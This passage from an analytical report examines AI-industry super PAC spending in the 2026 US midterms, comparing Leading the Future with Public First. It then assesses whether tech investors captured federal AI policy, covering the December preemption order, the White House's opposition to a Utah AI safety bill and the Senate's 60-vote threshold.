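Investors also tried to change who sits in Congress. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025, and that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million. The network also has a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors.

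Public First, which favors stricter rules, has received money from Anthropic and Dario Amodei. The results below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter AI rules |
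| Main named donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, the Brockmans, investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, lost a Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone does not explain his loss.

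The victory also had drawbacks. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million. Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. According to an Intercept analysis cited by HR NEWS, the two networks together put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the networks' change of tactics to a backlash from both parties.

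Leading the Future and a linked committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Stan's (2026) *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* reports that this was the AI groups' biggest bet of the general election and that most of the other Republicans they backed also lost. UA.News adds that a smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against two candidates who lost. Some winners have also disappointed their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favor of state AI rules.

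Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all during the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. Most of it therefore went to groups other than Leading the Future, and some of those work on other issues, such as crypto.

Andreessen and Horowitz fund Leading the Future together with the president of OpenAI, one of the companies Sacks accuses of trying to form a cartel. That donor list doesn't fit a contest between little tech and the frontier developers. Meanwhile, OpenAI has backed state laws as a route to a national standard, a strategy its policy chief calls "reverse federalism" (Stan 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*).

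### Whether the investors captured policy

The investors' intent is easier to establish than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because the investors say openly that they want to override state laws. Their lobbying, donations and government posts are also on record, and the December order did what they had asked for.

It is harder to show that the investors caused the order. Trump had promised lighter regulation before Sacks joined the administration, he wanted to stay ahead of China, and Google and OpenAI were asking for the same order. Early drafts and records of meetings could show what the investors added. There is stronger evidence of causation for two other decisions. The Times reported that in July 2025 Sacks and Huang argued in the Oval Office for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and that Trump agreed before the meeting ended. In May 2026 Trump called off a signing ceremony after Sacks telephoned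 him. Kahn (2026) notes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that much of Trump's own movement favored regulation, so the president was not simply following his supporters.

Carpenter and Moss's standard also requires policy to have moved away from the public interest. The investors have a reasonable case against Colorado's original law, because it covered many ordinary businesses that used AI and even the governor who signed it had doubts.

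Their case is much weaker in Utah, where Fiefia proposed a bill requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, with thresholds nearly identical to those in California's SB 53. In a February 2026 letter, while Sacks was still czar, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. A wish to protect startups cannot explain the White House's opposition, because the bill hardly affected them. The administration may have feared that other states would each write their own version, but then it could have asked Utah to copy California's law. Of the campaign's episodes, this one looks most like corrosive capture, though there is no evidence yet on whether investors had anything to do with the letter.

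The investors have also lost too often to be said to control AI policy. The Senate rejected their moratorium. Trump signed an order on model review in June despite Sacks's objections, and ten days later his Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, a step no investor is known to have requested. Techdirt concludes that the venture capitalists got access to Trump but not the policy they said they wanted. This fits Peltzman's model, especially since most voters want more regulation.

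The Senate's 60-vote threshold also works against the investors. Leading the Future's spokesman said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", which makes new federal rules easy to block. But preempting state laws also takes a federal law, which needs the same 60 votes. If Congress is deadlocked, state laws stay in force and states can keep adding to them, so investors who want to override those laws need Congress to act.

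More evidence may come out in 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats who will lead committees in the new Congress have promised to investigate ties between the White House and the technology industry. The committees could subpoena drafts of the December order and any messages between investors and the officials who wrote to Utah.
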